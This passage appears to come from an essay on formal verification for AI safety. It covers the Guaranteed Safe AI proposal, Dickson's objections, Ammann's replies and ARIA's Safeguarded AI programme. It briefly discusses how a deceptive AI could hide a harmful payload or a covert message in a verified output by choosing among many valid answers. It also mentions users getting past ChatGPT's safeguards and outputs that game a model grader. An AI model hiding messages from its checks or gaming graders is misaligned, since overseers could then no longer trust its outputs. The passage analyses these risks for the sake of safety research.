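Some researchers want to extend the check from finished objects to actions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an advanced AI system should never act on the world directly. Every output would first have to pass a verifier, much as every FunSearch program has to pass through the evaluator. Because the question is now about consequences, the verifier needs two further things. One is a world model, a mathematical description of what each output would cause. The other is a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part:

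| Part | Bottom of the scale | Middle | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
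| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | Automatic tests that adapt to the system's responses | A proof short enough for people to read |

For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of rules, and the world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other people's behaviour. A monitor would watch for signs that the model no longer fits actual conditions and hand control to a simpler backup system.

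Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A driverless car's million safe miles are evidence about its next million only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to sharing the road with driverless cars.

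The guarantee is relative to the world model, and it weakens over time. In a simple case from the paper, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a proof that holds in the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 and the system takes one step a second, this lower bound falls to about 37 percent after 10,000 steps, which is less than three hours. If ε is one in a million, the bound is still 99 percent after the same number of steps. Most of the safety therefore depends on ε, which cannot be proved and has to be estimated from evidence about the world.

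### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed against faults in the code, but not against a defective transistor or a failed landing. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

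Dalrymple and colleagues suggested verifying that a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effect on a person would require simulating several years in the life of a whole body, with its 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The data would also be lacking. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain fills 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same detail would need a million times as much.

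Nora Ammann, who co-authored the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. A model that shows only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Ammann calls this a sound over-approximation. For a virus, it would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pairing lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. Such a cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

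Showing that a DNA sequence cannot enter human cells is a good answer to the demand for whole-body simulation, but it is a narrower specification than showing that the sequence cannot cause harm. The sequence might code for a poison, or someone might insert it into cells by other means. The remaining problem is also hard. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals to verify DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

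Dickson also objects that engineers get estimates about physical systems, never guarantees. Ammann denies having promised certainty, since a proved bound such as "at most a 1 percent chance of overheating" would count as a guarantee. If a reliable backup exists, the guarantee only has to cover a short time. For example, a delivery robot might move at 2 metres per second and need 2 metres to stop. Before each one-second step, the verifier only needs to confirm that 4 metres are clear, 2 for the step and 2 for braking. If they are not, the backup brakes at once. The program that steers the robot does not have to be predictable. But the proof still assumes that the brakes work and that nobody steps into the gap, so Dickson's objection remains in a smaller, more manageable form.

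A deceptive system might also hide something harmful in an output that passes the check. Ammann proposes requiring proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. The prime factors of 8051 meet this condition, but cap sets of a given size do not. There are many of them, and a system could in principle encode a message in its choice of which one to output.

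Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the charge that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the system's model may exist only in a form that no person can audit, just as people can ride a bicycle without being able to write down the physics. The attacker's task is also easier, because a dangerous plan has to work only once, along one path, while a guarantee has to cover every path.

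The two sides disagree less about scope than their titles suggest. Ammann considers the approach poorly suited to chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and well suited to electricity grids and supply chains. But Ammann also aims it at AI systems that can exploit human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of that, and the proposal has no worked example. Its best available option is to keep people from talking to the system and let out only answers to narrow, formal questions.

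### Where the programme stands

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann now directs it. Its Technical Area 2 was to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine learning the method needs, but ARIA dropped the main phase of that work shortly before applications closed. It explained in November that the last four or five leading models had improved so quickly that it now expected many of the required abilities "to come online soon by default" (ARIA, 2025).

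In 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described a shift towards tools that others can use and towards applications, with cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first areas. The machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries and for Signal's code bear out the forecast about proof writing. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help with modelling the physical world. The first applications do not test that doubt, because people design software and chips and can write down most of the rules. A verified power grid would be stronger evidence against it, and a verified DNA synthesiser would be stronger still.

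### Tasks without an evaluator

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call society's resilience, its ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks. That emphasis makes sense if the gap persists, because resilience also helps against harms that no evaluator checks for.

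Part of the apparent gap between AI progress on proofs and progress on tasks such as judging a policy or choosing a research topic may come from how progress is measured. Progress on proofs is easy to see because a proof assistant's kernel can check each one and the accepted proofs can be counted, whereas progress on the other tasks could go unrecorded for years. A lack of progress on those tasks would be just as hard to detect, so the difficulty of measuring it gives no reason for optimism.

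Others expect evaluators to reach many more domains. According to Jason Wei's "law", AI's strongest results would then extend to those domains too. Hughes and colleagues point to experiments in which language models give feedback that once had to come from people. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write world models and specifications, partly by producing surprising examples that expose gaps in them. Experts would still have to read and approve the result, because a world model written entirely by AI could contain the AI's mistakes or deceptions.

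An assistant that helps people state what they want can turn a vague task into one with a real check, as when Anthropic and Theorem turned fuzz tests into theorems. A language model used as a grader can score any task, but a search for high scores will find outputs that the grader overrates. For example, a model could grade a thousand proposed school curricula in a few minutes, but schools would need years to find out whether the curricula it rated highest taught children any better.
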